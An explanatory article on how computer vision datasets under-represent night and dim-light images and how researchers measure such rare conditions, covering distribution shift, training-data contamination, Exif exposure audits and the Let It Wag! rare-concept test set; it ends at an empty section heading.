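# Testing vision models on conditions missing from their training data: night, dim light and other rare cases

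## What it means for a visual condition to be rare or absent

Computer vision models are programs that take an image or a video and return an answer about it, such as the name of an object, a label for every pixel or a reply to a question. They learn to do this from a training set, a large collection of example images. Researchers measure how well they do it on a test set, a separate collection for which the researchers already have the right answers. Most photographs in the common collections show well-lit scenes, so a high score on an ordinary test set does not show how well the model works at night or in dim light. Night, dim light and blur are examples of a *condition*, a property of how a picture was made or how it looks, rather than of the objects in it.

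Researchers build special test sets to measure how well models perform under unusual conditions, and scores on these sets are often low. A low score is not enough to show that the condition was absent from the training data, because a model can fail on a dark photograph for reasons unrelated to that data.

### Training and test distributions

A dataset's distribution describes what can appear in it and how often. If X is an image and Y is the right answer for it, the training pairs come from a distribution P(X, Y) and the test pairs from a distribution Q(X, Y). In the textbook case, P and Q are the same. When they differ, a model that has only minimised its average error on the training set may fail severely, as *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) explains. No model can generalise to test data that bear no resemblance to the training data.

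A photograph of a street crossing at midnight differs in nearly every pixel from one taken from the same spot at noon, but if a pedestrian is waiting in both, a model that reports whether one is there should give the same answer. Statisticians use the term *covariate shift* ("covariate" is their word for an input) for a change in what the inputs look like that leaves the right answer for each input the same. In symbols, P(X) and Q(X) differ, but P(Y | X), the probability of each answer given the image, equals Q(Y | X). *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a classifier that learns cats and dogs from photographs and then has to sort cartoons of them. The chapter also describes *label shift*, in which the mix of right answers changes but each kind of thing looks the same as before, as when a street has fewer pedestrians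 after midnight.

Test images are *out-of-distribution* (OOD) for a model when they differ in kind from the images it learned from. A midnight street photograph is OOD for a model trained only on daytime photographs, but not for one trained on images from taxi cameras that run around the clock. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most researchers who work on detecting OOD images use the term for images of new object classes, and only some also use it for covariate shift. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) argues that only the training images are unambiguously in-distribution, so anyone who builds an OOD test set must choose subjectively where the difference in kind begins.

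*Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2020) separates day, twilight and night by the height of the sun, which can be calculated from where and when a picture was taken. The rule is clear, but it puts a floodlit shopping street and an unlit lane in the same category.

The *long tail* consists of the many kinds of image that each occur rarely in a dataset. *The Devil is in the Tails* (2017) found this pattern in collections of wildlife pictures, where a few species have many examples and most have few. *Describing Common Human Visual Actions in Images* (2015) counted what people are doing in photographs from MS COCO, a widely used collection. Actions with fewer than 2,000 occurrences made up 90% of the kinds of action but only 27% of the occurrences. A model that failed on all of them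 could still be right 73% of the time, so an average score can hide a failure in the tail.

### New, rare or absent

Suppose a vision model misses a pedestrian in a photograph taken at midnight. Someone who blames the training data could mean that the photograph was new to the model, because the training set contained neither it nor a near copy. They could mean that night was rare, because only a small share of the training photographs were taken at night. Or they could mean that night was absent, because the training set contained no night photographs.

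Newness is the weakest of these claims. A photograph of the street at noon today is new to every existing model, and nobody expects it to cause trouble on that account. Yet it is the claim that researchers most often check, by removing duplicates. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, separate two ways in which a training set can spoil a test:

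- *Sample contamination* is the presence of test images, or near copies of them, in the training data. It refutes the claim that the images are new.
- *Domain contamination* is the presence in the training data of other images of the kind under test, though not the test images themselves. It refutes the claim that the condition was absent.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues themselves studied drawings, paintings and other renditions of objects. They used CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with their captions and often serves as the image-reading part of larger systems. CLIP learns from web-scale datasets such as LAION-400M, which hold hundreds of millions of images or more, collected from the web with little human selection. Earlier work had removed the images that closely resembled the test images from such a dataset. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of the remaining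 images, more than ten million, were still renditions. Similarly, deleting every copy of the midnight street image would leave images of other midnight streets in the dataset.

Research on language models makes a similar distinction, with one more level. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) lists three kinds of overlap between training and test data: exact copies of test questions, items with the same meaning as a test question, and material from the same source as the test, as when someone splits one benchmark at random into two halves. Any of these can raise the score above what a model trained without the overlap would get. For pictures, the equivalent of a reworded question might be a second photograph of the same street at midnight, taken from a step to the left.

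Whether domain contamination is a problem depends on what a test is meant to find out. Someone buying a security camera wants to know whether it works at night, and is glad if its makers trained it on plenty of night footage. But a researcher can't use that camera to find out whether a model can apply what it learned from daytime images in the dark.

Under covariate shift, engineers can correct for a rare condition by giving each training image x the weight Q(x)/P(x), its probability in the test set divided by its probability in the training set. If night photographs make up 1% of the training set and half of the test set, each night photograph gets a weight of 50 and each daytime photograph a weight of about 0.5. If the training set has no night photographs, calculating their weight would mean dividing by zero. Dive into Deep Learning notes that the method works only if every test example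 had some chance of occurring in training.

### Common alone, rare in combination

A condition can be common in a training set and still be missing for the objects being tested. A web-scale dataset might contain many night pictures, because people often photograph city skylines after dark, and many pictures of colanders, but almost none of colanders at night. Combinations generally have a longer tail of rare cases than their parts do. *Action Classification via Concepts and Attributes* (2016) reports that, in a large collection of annotated photographs, the long tail is much more marked for pairs of an object and an attribute than for either alone.

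It is less clear how much such gaps hurt performance. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on photographs of every class of object, together with different selections of drawn images, and tested all the models on sketches of the same withheld classes. This is like training a model on photographs of cats and dogs, and sketches of cats, then testing it on a sketch of a dog.

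| Training images | Accuracy on sketches of the withheld classes |
| --- | --- |
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs, and sketches of other classes | 19.2% |
| Photographs and four other drawn styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Photographs, four other drawn styles, and sketches of other classes | 28.1% |
| As in the row above, plus sketches of the withheld classes | 44.3% |

The missing combination lowered accuracy by about 16 points even when the training images were otherwise varied. Sketches of other classes did not help. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model learns a shortcut, assuming that any sketch belongs to one of the classes it has seen in sketches. When they replaced those sketches with sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers in the test, accuracy rose from 19.2% to 27.1% without the other drawn styles and from 28.1% to 36.9% with them. A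 model whose night pictures nearly all show skylines might similarly treat darkness as a sign of a skyline, but these experiments varied artistic style and did not test lighting.

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) report a more hopeful result in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*. They selected ordinary captioned photographs whose objects all occurred in a model's training data, but never all together. These made up 17–44% of the test samples for finding the right image for a caption, depending on the training set, and CLIP did about as well on them as on familiar combinations. The geometric mean of the objects' separate frequencies predicted success. For an object with a million training images and another with a hundred, that mean is 10,000, so the scarcer object lowers the predicted performance on the pair.

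Wiedemer and colleagues counted only tangible objects. They expect that pairs of an object and an attribute may behave like pairs of objects, but their method could not reliably detect stylistic properties in images. Darkness may behave differently, because it changes the whole appearance of a cup, while placing a laptop next to the cup does not. In that respect, night is probably closer to the sketches than to the pairs of objects.

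### Why accuracy falls in the dark

When a model does worse on a street scene at midnight than at noon, the cause may be the model's training, the image or the street itself.

A vision model may fail on a night photograph because it never learned what things look like at night. A person can easily tell that a pair of white discs is a car and a pale upright shape is a pedestrian. The model can't recognize them because it learned to identify cars by their painted bodies and pedestrians by their clothes, which are hard to see at night. Training it on suitable night images would help.

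A failure comes from the image itself when the image no longer holds the information needed to identify an object. Underexposure, noise and motion blur can all make an object impossible to recognise. Sakaridis and colleagues measured this with Dark Zurich, a set of images from drives along the same routes by day, at twilight and at night. Annotators first labelled the regions of each night image that they could identify with certainty. They then labelled the image again with a daytime picture of the same place beside it. Of the 366.8 million labelled pixels, 90.2 million, about a quarter, lay in regions that the annotators could not identify from the night image alone. This figure estimates what people can see and is not a strict limit for machines, since a model might use differences in brightness too faint for the eye. Where no such differences remain, a model can only guess from the surroundings.

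The street also changes at night, as shops close, traffic thins out and windows light up. If the objects that remain are harder to recognize, accuracy falls even for a model trained on millions of night photographs. Researchers try to rule this out with a *paired test set*, which shows the same scenes under two conditions. Outdoors, the pairing is never perfect. Dark Zurich's paired images were taken from nearly the same camera position, but a car that was there in the afternoon may have left by evening.

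Of these causes, only the failure to learn the condition concerns training. Changing the training while keeping the test images fixed can isolate it. Sakaridis and colleagues began with a model that had learned to label street scenes from daytime images. It scored 28.5% on the night images of Dark Zurich in mean intersection over union, a measure of how far the predicted regions overlap the true ones. They then trained it further on daytime pictures that a program had restyled as twilight and night, and on unlabelled real pictures of Zurich by day and at twilight. The score rose to 42.5%. Both scores came from the same night images, so neither lost information nor changed scenes can explain the 14-point gain.

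Some of that gain may come from training on images taken in Zurich with the same camera. The gain was smaller, from 26.6% to 34.9%, on night images from another collection not used in training. Four methods that instead processed the test images, by enhancing them or converting them to look like day, lowered the original model's score to between 7.2% and 23.0%. Sakaridis and colleagues attribute this drop to the remaining differences between processed night images and real daytime ones.

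### When darkness removes the evidence

Lost information also undermines the description of night as covariate shift, which assumes that P(Y | X), the probability of each answer given the input, is the same by day and by night. In an invented example, each patch from the upper half of the street picture shows either sky or building, and 40% of patches are sky at both noon and midnight. At noon every sky patch is bright, while a tenth of building patches are nearly black and the rest are grey, so a nearly black patch is never sky. On a moonless night with the lamps out, every patch is nearly black, so the probability that such a patch is sky is 40%. P(Y | X) for sky has therefore risen from 0 to 0.4 for the same pixels, although the street and the proportions of sky and building have not changed.

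A model that judges each patch by its brightness can be right every time at noon. At midnight, its rule that black means building is right 60% of the time. The best rule anyone could derive from a million such night patches would be no more accurate, so none of the 40-point drop in accuracy comes from training. Real models also use outlines and position, which reduces the effect but does not remove it where those are not visible either.

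Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, proves for classification that two distributions related by covariate shift on the full inputs can lose that relation when the inputs lose information, for instance when many values are mapped to one. If the test data stay within the range the training data cover, the relation is certain to survive only if the reduced inputs keep everything in the full inputs that bears on the answer. In the example, the full input is the surface in front of the lens and the light falling on it, and a sensor that records different surfaces as the same black loses what distinguishes them. Covariate shift is therefore a reasonable description of dusk or a well-lit street at night, but not of darkness so deep that the evidence for the answer disappears.

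### Kinds of evidence for absence

Researchers who argue that a condition was missing from a model's training, or nearly so, draw on four kinds of evidence.

- **Counting:** they search the training data for the condition and report how often it occurs, much as *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (2024) and *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) do for objects and other concepts.
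- **Controlled training:** they assemble the training set themselves, leave the condition out and train a model from the start, as Kempf and colleagues did with sketches.
- **Design of the images:** they produce test images of a kind that the web is unlikely to contain, going beyond the familiar blur and noise of older test sets such as ImageNet-C.
- **Inference from scores:** they treat a steep fall in accuracy as a sign that the images are foreign to the model, in line with a definition that *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* discusses, on which a set of images counts as OOD once accuracy on it drops below a chosen threshold.

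## How much night and dim light photographic datasets contain

Digital cameras record how each picture was taken in the image file's *Exif metadata*. This usually includes the shutter speed, the aperture (the width of the lens opening) and the sensor's sensitivity, along with the date and time. In dim light a camera needs a longer exposure, a wider opening or a more sensitive sensor than in sunshine, so researchers can use the camera settings to estimate how brightly lit a scene was without looking at the picture.

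*SNAP* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2025) used this method to audit 13 datasets that researchers commonly use to train and test vision models. The smallest, VOC2007, has 10,000 photographs, and the largest, COYO, lists 747 million images with captions. Together the 13 list about 1.3 billion images. Many of the recent ones contain only links to their images, and some of the links no longer work, so Kotseruba and Tsotsos could download only 980 million. Of these, 44.7 million had all three camera settings in their metadata.

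| Dataset | Images listed | Images with all three settings | Share of listed images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COCO | 164,000 | 68,600 | 41.8% |
| ImageNet | 1.6 million | 59,700 | 3.8% |
| YFCC15M | 15.4 million | 9.5 million | 61.6% |
| WIT | 26.5 million | 12.1 million | 45.7% |
| LAION-400M | 413.6 million | 5.8 million | 1.4% |
| COYO | 747 million | 15.3 million | 2.1% |
| All 13 datasets | 1.3 billion | 44.7 million | 3.3% |

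Datasets drawn from Wikipedia or the photo-sharing site Flickr are the most likely to retain image metadata, and those built from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, are the least likely. WIT (from Wikipedia) and YFCC15M (from Flickr) make up about 3% of the listed images but 48% of those with camera settings, so these two datasets heavily influence any pooled figure.

Kotseruba and Tsotsos concluded that most of the photographs with recorded camera settings were taken in well-lit indoor and outdoor spaces. The camera chose the exposure, fully or partly, in 72% of all photographs with metadata, and the photographer set it by hand in 26%. The pictures are also old. Most photographs in ImageNet, long the standard collection for training programs to recognise objects, date from before 2009, and its category for phones consists mainly of flip phones and phones with keyboards.

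### From camera settings to light

To compare the lighting of different photographs, Kotseruba and Tsotsos combined the three settings into one number, the *exposure value* (EV):

EV = log₂(N²/t) − log₂(ISO/100)

Here N is the aperture number, which is larger for a narrower opening, t is the shutter time in seconds, and ISO is the sensitivity on the standard ISO scale. If the picture is correctly exposed, the light in the scene doubles with each increase of 1 in EV.

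For a photograph taken at f/8 (N = 8), 1/125 of a second and ISO 100, N²/t is 64 × 125 = 8,000, and the base-2 logarithm of 8,000 is about 13. The sensitivity term is log₂(1) = 0, so the EV is about 13. For a second photograph, taken at f/2.8, 1/30 of a second and ISO 1600, N²/t is 7.84 × 30, or about 235, and its base-2 logarithm is about 7.9. Subtracting the sensitivity term, log₂(16) = 4, gives an EV of about 4. The difference of nine steps means the second scene had about 1/500 as much light as the first.

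*Statistic analysis of millions of digital photos 2017* (Wueller and Fageth, 2018) converts EV into lux, a measure of how much light falls on a surface. Assuming that an average scene reflects 18% of its light, EV 1 equals 5 lux, and each further step doubles the figure. The two photographs above would correspond to about 20,000 lux and 40 lux. The conversion is rough. When Kotseruba and Tsotsos photographed objects under lamps that gave 1,000 lux, the camera's automatic settings were closest to EV 11, which converts to 5,120 lux.

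### Dim scenes and dark pictures

The 2025 audit gives no percentage for dim scenes, but an earlier study by some of the same researchers does. In *A Possible Reason for why Data-Driven Beats Theory-Driven Computer Vision*, Tsotsos, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019) sorted about 68,600 COCO training photographs by exposure value (EV). They put 61% in the high range (EV 11 and above), 27% in the medium range (EV 8 to 10) and 12% in the low range (EV 7 and below, or up to 320 lux).

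The 12% may be too low. Tsotsos and colleagues print a formula that adds the sensitivity term to N²/t instead of dividing N²/t by it. For the dim photograph in the example, the printed formula gives 235 + 16 = 251 and an EV of 8, which would move the picture from the low range to the medium one. This may only be a misprint, but if they used the printed formula, they overestimated the light in every photograph with a sensitivity above ISO 100.

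*Getting to Know Low-light Images with The Exclusively Dark Dataset* (Loh and Chan, 2018) gives a figure for COCO that is about 50 times smaller. It reports low-light shares of approximately 0.23% for COCO, 0.03% for ImageNet and 1.34% for PASCAL VOC, the series that includes VOC2007. It does not explain the counting method, so the figures are hard to check.

Much of the gap probably comes from the difference between a dim scene and a dark picture. A living room in the evening may have 100 lux, well within the range that Tsotsos and colleagues class as low, yet an ordinary camera will make a bright picture of it by keeping the shutter open longer and raising the sensitivity. Loh and Chan searched for pictures that look dark or have strong contrasts of light. Their ten types of low-light image also include daytime scenes, such as objects in shadow, and rooms with a bright window.

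Cameras largely even out differences in light in consumer photographs. Wueller and Fageth, in *Statistic Analysis of Millions of Digital Photos*, examined 4.8 million pictures that customers of a European photo-printing company had sent in by November 2007. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, pictures taken on the camera's tungsten-lamp setting averaged 95, and those taken on the daylight setting averaged 113. Yet by the typical exposure values they list, a room lit by tungsten lamps has less than a sixteenth of the light of a sunny day outdoors.

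The difference between the two kinds of count matters for a vision model because the model receives only the picture. It can learn about noise, blur and yellowish light from a well-exposed photograph of a dim room, but not what a cup looks like when it is barely distinguishable from the table. COCO has a fair number of well-exposed photographs of dim scenes and, if Loh and Chan's count is roughly right, very few in which objects are that hard to see.

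### Whether bright settings mean daylight

Part of the argument that the datasets are well lit rests on the share of pictures taken with automatic exposure. Kotseruba and Tsotsos reasonably infer from this share that most of the pictures are well exposed. This also supports the use of EV, since the formula gives the light in a scene only if the exposure was right. But the share isn't evidence of daylight, because people leave their cameras on automatic after dark too. EV is less reliable for the 26% of pictures with manual settings, since the photographer may have made them too dark or too bright, on purpose or by mistake.

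A low EV also doesn't show that a photo was taken at night. The example at EV 4 could be a lamplit street at midnight or a bedroom at noon with the curtains drawn. The two look quite different, and a training set with a million curtained bedrooms might still contain no dark streets.

Flash causes an error in the other direction. Its light counts towards the exposure value (EV), as Wueller and Fageth point out, so a flash photograph of guests at a midnight garden party can have the same EV as one taken outdoors on an overcast afternoon. Their earlier study puts a typical portrait with flash at about EV 10 and cloudy skies at EV 7 to 11. This error could affect many pictures, especially older ones, since the flash fired in 43.6% of the photographs with metadata in 2007 and in 19% in 2017. An audit could use metadata to set these pictures aside. *Self-Supervised AI-Generated Image Detection*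 (2025) notes that Exif has a tag for whether and how the flash fired. In 2007, practically every photograph with metadata had this tag.

*Places in the Wild* (Greene, 2026) presents 67,574 photographs from 810 places around New York, nearly all taken with automatic exposure. The sensitivity was between ISO 100 and 400 in 73% of them, and the shutter time was shorter than 1/60 of a second in 90%. Greene interprets these settings as a strong bias towards "well-lit, outdoor environments", but 394 of the 810 places, almost half, are indoors. Although the settings may well show that the rooms were bright, they are a poor guide to whether a photograph was taken indoors and, for the same reason, to whether it was taken during the day.

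### Images without metadata

In LAION-400M, 98.6% of the listed images have no recorded camera settings. If the 5.8 million that do were a random sample, they would give the share of dim scenes to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, but they were not drawn at random. If 12% of them were dim, as in COCO, that would establish only that 0.17% of LAION-400M is dim and 1.2% is not, leaving the other 98.6% undetermined.

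Images with and without metadata are likely to differ. *EXIF as Language* (2023) found most tags missing from the test datasets it examined, and explains that people often remove them for privacy. Editing software can destroy them, and in 2007 many phone cameras did not write them. Web-scale datasets also contain drawings, logos and charts that never had any. The direction of the resulting bias is unclear. The audit would miss dim pictures if phone snapshots of evenings out lose their tags more often than hobbyists' landscapes do, and bright ones if shops strip the tags from product photographs made in bright studios. Searching captions or using a program to label what each image shows would cover images without metadata too, but would introduce other errors.

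### Clock times and locations

An audit could use the time and place of each photograph to apply Dark Zurich's rule, which classifies images by the sun's height. This would often distinguish a curtained bedroom from a street at midnight, although a windowless office at noon would still count as day. Kotseruba and Tsotsos used the dates in the metadata to show how old the pictures are, but did not report dividing them into day and night.

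Location is often missing. Wueller and Fageth found GPS coordinates in only 9.4% of their 2017 photographs, up from 0.6% ten years earlier. Clock times are recorded more often but are less reliable. *Who's Time Is It Anyway?* compared the camera's clock with the local time according to GPS in 10 million public Flickr photographs and found a difference of more than an hour in 37% of them. An error of an hour matters little except around sunrise and sunset, but a larger one can give a daytime photograph a night timestamp. For example, a camera still set to London time in January records noon in Tokyo as three in the morning.

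In *What Time Tells Us?*, Lin, Hu and Jiao (2025) tried to correct such errors. They started from an existing collection of photographs with times and locations, drawn partly from Flickr, and inspected pictures that looked too bright for their night-time clock readings, except those taken near the poles, where the sun can shine at midnight. They also removed images that were not natural photographs. Daytime pictures far outnumbered night ones among the 130,906 that remained. They describe no matching search for daytime pictures that looked too dark, so the cleaning may have removed more pictures mislabelled as night than it recovered night pictures mislabelled as day. Even so, the result supports the daylight bias with evidence that does not rely on exposure settings.

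The imbalance affected what models learned from the collection. When Lin and colleagues retrained two earlier models on it to predict the hour a photograph was taken, both almost never predicted an hour between 1 and 5 a.m. Their own model, trained on the same pictures, spread its predictions more evenly, so the shortage of night pictures alone did not make those hours impossible to learn.

### Day and night in other collections

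Several smaller collections come with counts of day and night images. *Dark Side Augmentation* (2023) reports them for photographs that researchers use to train programs to find pictures of the same place, and *MariData* (2026) reports them for images of scenes at sea. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) gives the composition of Dark Zurich's training images, which researchers collected by deliberately driving at night. *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (2026) uses images from camera traps, which take a picture when an animal moves in front of them.

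| Collection | Day | Night | Night images per 100 day images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Place photographs (*Dark Side Augmentation*) | 86,385 | 10,039 | 12 |
| Scenes at sea (*MariData*) | 2,894 | 703 | 24 |
| Dark Zurich, training images (*What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*) | 3,041 | 2,416 | 79 |
| Camera traps (*Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation*) | 3,176 | 3,702 | 117 |

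The datasets define day and night differently. Dark Zurich has another 2,920 images from twilight, and the scenes at sea include 2,283 from sunrise and sunset. For the camera traps, day means 10:00 to 18:00 and night means 23:00 to 04:00. None of these collections is a random sample of the world's photographs, so the ratios show how much the collection method affects the balance between day and night images, but they provide little evidence about LAION-400M.

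The closest thing to a random sample is 10,000 of the consumer photographs from 2007. Wueller and Fageth selected them and had each one sorted by eye into a single category. Of these, 28 (0.3%) were classed as night images. The number taken at night was higher, because a portrait at a night-time party counted as a portrait.

Compilers of street image datasets often have to correct for the imbalance. Global StreetScapes holds ten million images from two websites where volunteers upload street photographs. According to *A Contrastive Learning Framework Empowered by Attention-based Feature Adaptation* (2026), its compilers labelled a random sample of about 10,000 by hand, then selected more than 50,000 others to balance the categories for lighting, weather and type of vehicle or other platform. The share of night images in the enlarged subset therefore reflects this correction.

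Night images with detailed labels are even scarcer. *Night-time Scene Parsing with a Large Real Dataset* (2020) presents NightCity, a set of 4,297 night street scenes in which annotators marked what every region shows. At the time, the driving dataset BDD100K had 345 such images, some with label errors, and Dark Zurich had 151. Models that learn to label street scenes pixel by pixel usually can't use night images without these labels, though models that learn from captions can. A dataset may therefore contain many night images but almost none that a pixel-labeling model can learn from.

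Night images also cover a narrow range of scenes. Those in *MariData* mostly show lit coasts rather than open sea. A program trained on them to turn day images into night ones added streaks of electric light to pictures of the open ocean. *NPR* (2023), a paper on recognising streets at night, rejected several existing night collections because their photographers had preferred distant views and skylines. So a dataset can contain many night images but few that help a model recognise a pedestrian on a dark pavement.

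### Why people take fewer photographs in the dark

The simplest reason datasets contain few night photographs is that people sleep for much of the night. Lin and colleagues found the most photographs at the hours when people are most active. Camera traps offer a rough comparison because they work while people sleep. The camera-trap images in the table average about 400 for each hour of the daytime window and 740 for each hour of the night window. Part of the difference arises because many of the animals are active after dark, but the comparison shows that darkness itself need not keep a camera from collecting pictures.

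Older cameras discouraged photography in dim light. In the 2007 photographs, the flash came on whenever the light fell below about EV 8. By 2017, people were taking pictures without flash at levels down to 5 lux, and Wueller and Fageth describe low-light photography as a recent development. ImageNet dates mostly from before this change, so its share of dim pictures is a poor guide to the share in newer collections. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found a wider range of exposures in the newer LAION-400M.

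Selection then removes some of the dark pictures that people do take. Wueller and Fageth's photographs are only those that customers liked enough to print. Lin and colleagues built a second test set from 53 fixed webcams, which record through the night, but discarded the noisiest images. The remaining images were spread more evenly over the day than the Flickr photographs but still over-represented daylight. The filter probably contributed to this, because noise is worst in the dark. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* observes that labelling is another obstacle, because annotators struggle with poorly lit images.

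### Datasets for judging image quality

Researchers have made the same complaint in the neighbouring field of image-quality assessment, the task of judging how good a photograph looks and what is wrong with it. In *NightIQA*, Tian, Yi and colleagues (2026) call the existing datasets of real photographs for this task "overwhelmingly daytime-centric". They cite well-known collections, including KonIQ-10k and SPAQ, which both consist of pictures from consumer devices, but give no count of night images in any of them. The claim is plausible, given how few night images Wueller and Fageth found among consumer photographs, but it still needs a count to confirm it. Tian and colleagues also mention an exception, a night-time dataset called NNID, which they find inadequate because it comes from outdated cameras and gives each picture only a single score.

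Their own dataset contains 1,769 night photographs, taken with deliberate noise, blur, camera shake and wrong exposure at three levels of severity. Underexposure is the main fault in 43% of the pictures and overexposure in 18%. Night photographs can be overexposed because street lamps and neon signs can be too bright for a camera while everything around them is too dark. Because the photographers caused these faults on purpose, the percentages do not show how common each one is in ordinary night photographs.

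Tian and colleagues then wrote 1,078 multiple-choice questions about 816 of the pictures and tested existing vision-language models on them. These models take images and text as input and answer in text. Random guessing gets about 25% right. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 58% and Qwen3.5-397B scored 80%. A much smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, outscored all of the existing models tested after it was trained on artificially degraded images and 953 of the real night photographs. Tian and colleagues take this as a sign that performance is limited by a lack of suitable data rather than by model size.

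The test does not fully support that conclusion. The extra training also taught the small model the questions' terms for faults and grades of severity, which would have helped with daytime pictures too. Because all the questions are about night photographs, a low score could reflect difficulty with night or with judging image quality in general. Models that score up to 80% on such questions without training on this dataset have probably learned something about night.

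### A small share of a very large dataset

The same low percentage yields far more dark images in LAION-400M than in COCO, because LAION-400M is far larger. Loh and Chan's 0.23% of COCO comes to 565 pictures, too few to cover 80 kinds of object in many kinds of darkness. If night images were as common in LAION-400M as in the consumer photographs of 2007, at 28 in 10,000, it would contain about 1.2 million of them. Even at the 0.03% that Loh and Chan report for ImageNet, it would have 124,000 low-light images, 17 times as many as the 7,363 they gathered for their own dataset. These figures are illustrations, since nobody has shown that either rate holds for the web. But the true rate would have to be extraordinarily low for a dataset of this size to contain no night images.

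For models trained on web-scale data, the claim that night is rare is much easier to defend than the claim that it is missing. Rarity may still matter, because if only 28 in 10,000 training images show night, getting them right might improve a model's average performance very little.

The number of night images also falls quickly for particular objects. If one image in 10,000 shows a colander, LAION-400M has about 41,000 images of colanders. If 28 in 10,000 of those were taken at night, there would be about 116 night images of colanders, and fewer if night photographers favour skylines.

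## Counting rare content in a training corpus: the Let It Wag! test set

The estimate of 116 night images of colanders used an assumed rate for colanders and a rate for night taken from consumer photographs. Researchers can replace the assumed rate with a real count by searching the training data for colanders. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often each of 4,029 *concepts* appeared in five collections of captioned images, the largest of which was LAION-400M. The concepts came from 27 existing test sets, and most are objects, such as goldfish, but some are places (an abbey) or actions (brushing teeth). They compared the counts with the accuracy of CLIP models, then built a new test set, Let It Wag!, from concepts that were rare in the training data.

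### Counting in captions and in images

In the captions, Udandarao and colleagues reduced each noun to its dictionary form and built an index of the captions that contain each word. For a two-word concept, such as "letter opener", they looked up each word and kept the captions that contain both, even if the words aren't adjacent.

Images have no words to index, so the researchers used RAM++, a model that tags pictures with the things they show. They gave it the list of concepts, with a short description of each written by GPT-4, and it returned a probability that each concept was present in a given image. They accepted a tag only if the probability was at least 0.7, because thresholds of 0.5 and 0.6 let in more images that did not match the concept. The stricter threshold misses some genuine examples, but they preferred that to including more false ones.

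The final count for a concept includes an image only if the caption mentions the concept and the tagger detects it in the image. A picture of a colander captioned "summer sale" doesn't count, and neither does a picture of an empty shelf captioned "colander, out of stock". In 5% of the pairs in LAION-400M and 36% of those in YFCC15M, the caption and the image shared none of the listed concepts. When the researchers checked 200 pairs from each collection by hand, they judged 7% and 40.5% to be mismatched.

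### What a log-linear relation means

A CLIP model can classify an image without special training for the task, by comparing it with the names of all the possible classes and choosing the best match. Udandarao and colleagues found that its accuracy on a concept rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the concept's count:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(count)

Each tenfold increase in the count therefore goes with a gain of b percentage points. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, for concepts grouped by their count in the training data. ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 are image networks, and ViT-L/14 is the larger. CC-3M and CC-12M are collections of about 3 million and 12 million captioned images.

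| Training data and model | Count 0 | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CC-3M, ViT-B/16 | 4.3 | 12.0 | 17.2 | 27.5 | 39.2 |
| CC-12M, ViT-B/16 | 16.5 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 |
| LAION-400M, ViT-B/16 | 51.8 | 52.1 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 70.7 |
| LAION-400M, ViT-L/14 | 60.4 | 58.9 | 62.4 | 67.6 | 76.7 |

For the ViT-B/16 model trained on LAION-400M, accuracy rises by 18.6 points over three tenfold increases in the number of training images for a concept, or about 6 points per increase. If that rate held, a concept with 1,000 training images and 60% accuracy would need 10,000 images to reach 66%, 100,000 to reach 72% and a million to reach 78%. The last 6 points would take 900,000 extra images, compared with 9,000 for the first 6. The actual gains are 5.0, 4.2 and 9.4 points, so a constant rate is an approximation.

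The first column matters most for claims that a concept is absent from the training data. Udandarao and colleagues left concepts with a count of zero out of their main analysis, because the counting misses some examples, and reported them separately. They say accuracy is significantly lower on these concepts than on the others. That is true of the models trained on CC-3M and CC-12M, but the two LAION-400M models in the table do about as well on concepts with a count of zero as on those with 1 to 10 images. The larger of the two has 60% accuracy on the concepts with a count of zero.

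Missed examples are a likely explanation. A search that misses a fixed share of the images leaves far more uncounted in LAION-400M than in CC-3M, which is over a hundred times smaller. A count of zero in a web-scale dataset is therefore weak evidence that the thing is absent. The model may also recognise a red-necked grebe, which had a count of zero, by combining what it learned from pictures of other grebes with the meaning of "red-necked".

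### Building the test set

Let It Wag! has 290 categories, which Udandarao and colleagues chose from the least frequent concepts in LAION-400M. Many are bird species, such as Cassin's finch, or aircraft models. Others are household objects such as ladles and letter openers. The median count is 97.5 and the highest is 9,489, for partridges and bank swallows. The researchers say they removed every concept with a count of zero, but their statistics list three such concepts, including the red-necked grebe.

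Concepts that are rare in one collection tend to be rare in the others. Correlations between concept counts in four of the collections range from 0.63 to 0.97. The test is therefore reasonable for models whose training data are secret, such as OpenAI's original CLIP, provided that those data also came from the web.

The researchers gathered the test images from Flickr and two search engines, and searched only for images from after January 2023 to reduce overlap with existing training sets. They note that this does not rule out overlap. An old photograph can reappear on a new page, for example. A program discarded the 5% of images least similar to the rest and removed near duplicates. People then checked the remaining labels by hand, and a second program removed further duplicates. Finally, the researchers evened out the number of images per category, which left about 130,000 images, or 448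 in each.

The filter that discards unusual images would be more likely than chance to remove a photograph of an eel in near darkness, because such a photograph looks unlike most others of eels. Let It Wag! therefore probably tests rare objects under ordinary conditions, but a test for night needs common objects photographed in the dark.

### Scores in 2024 and 2026

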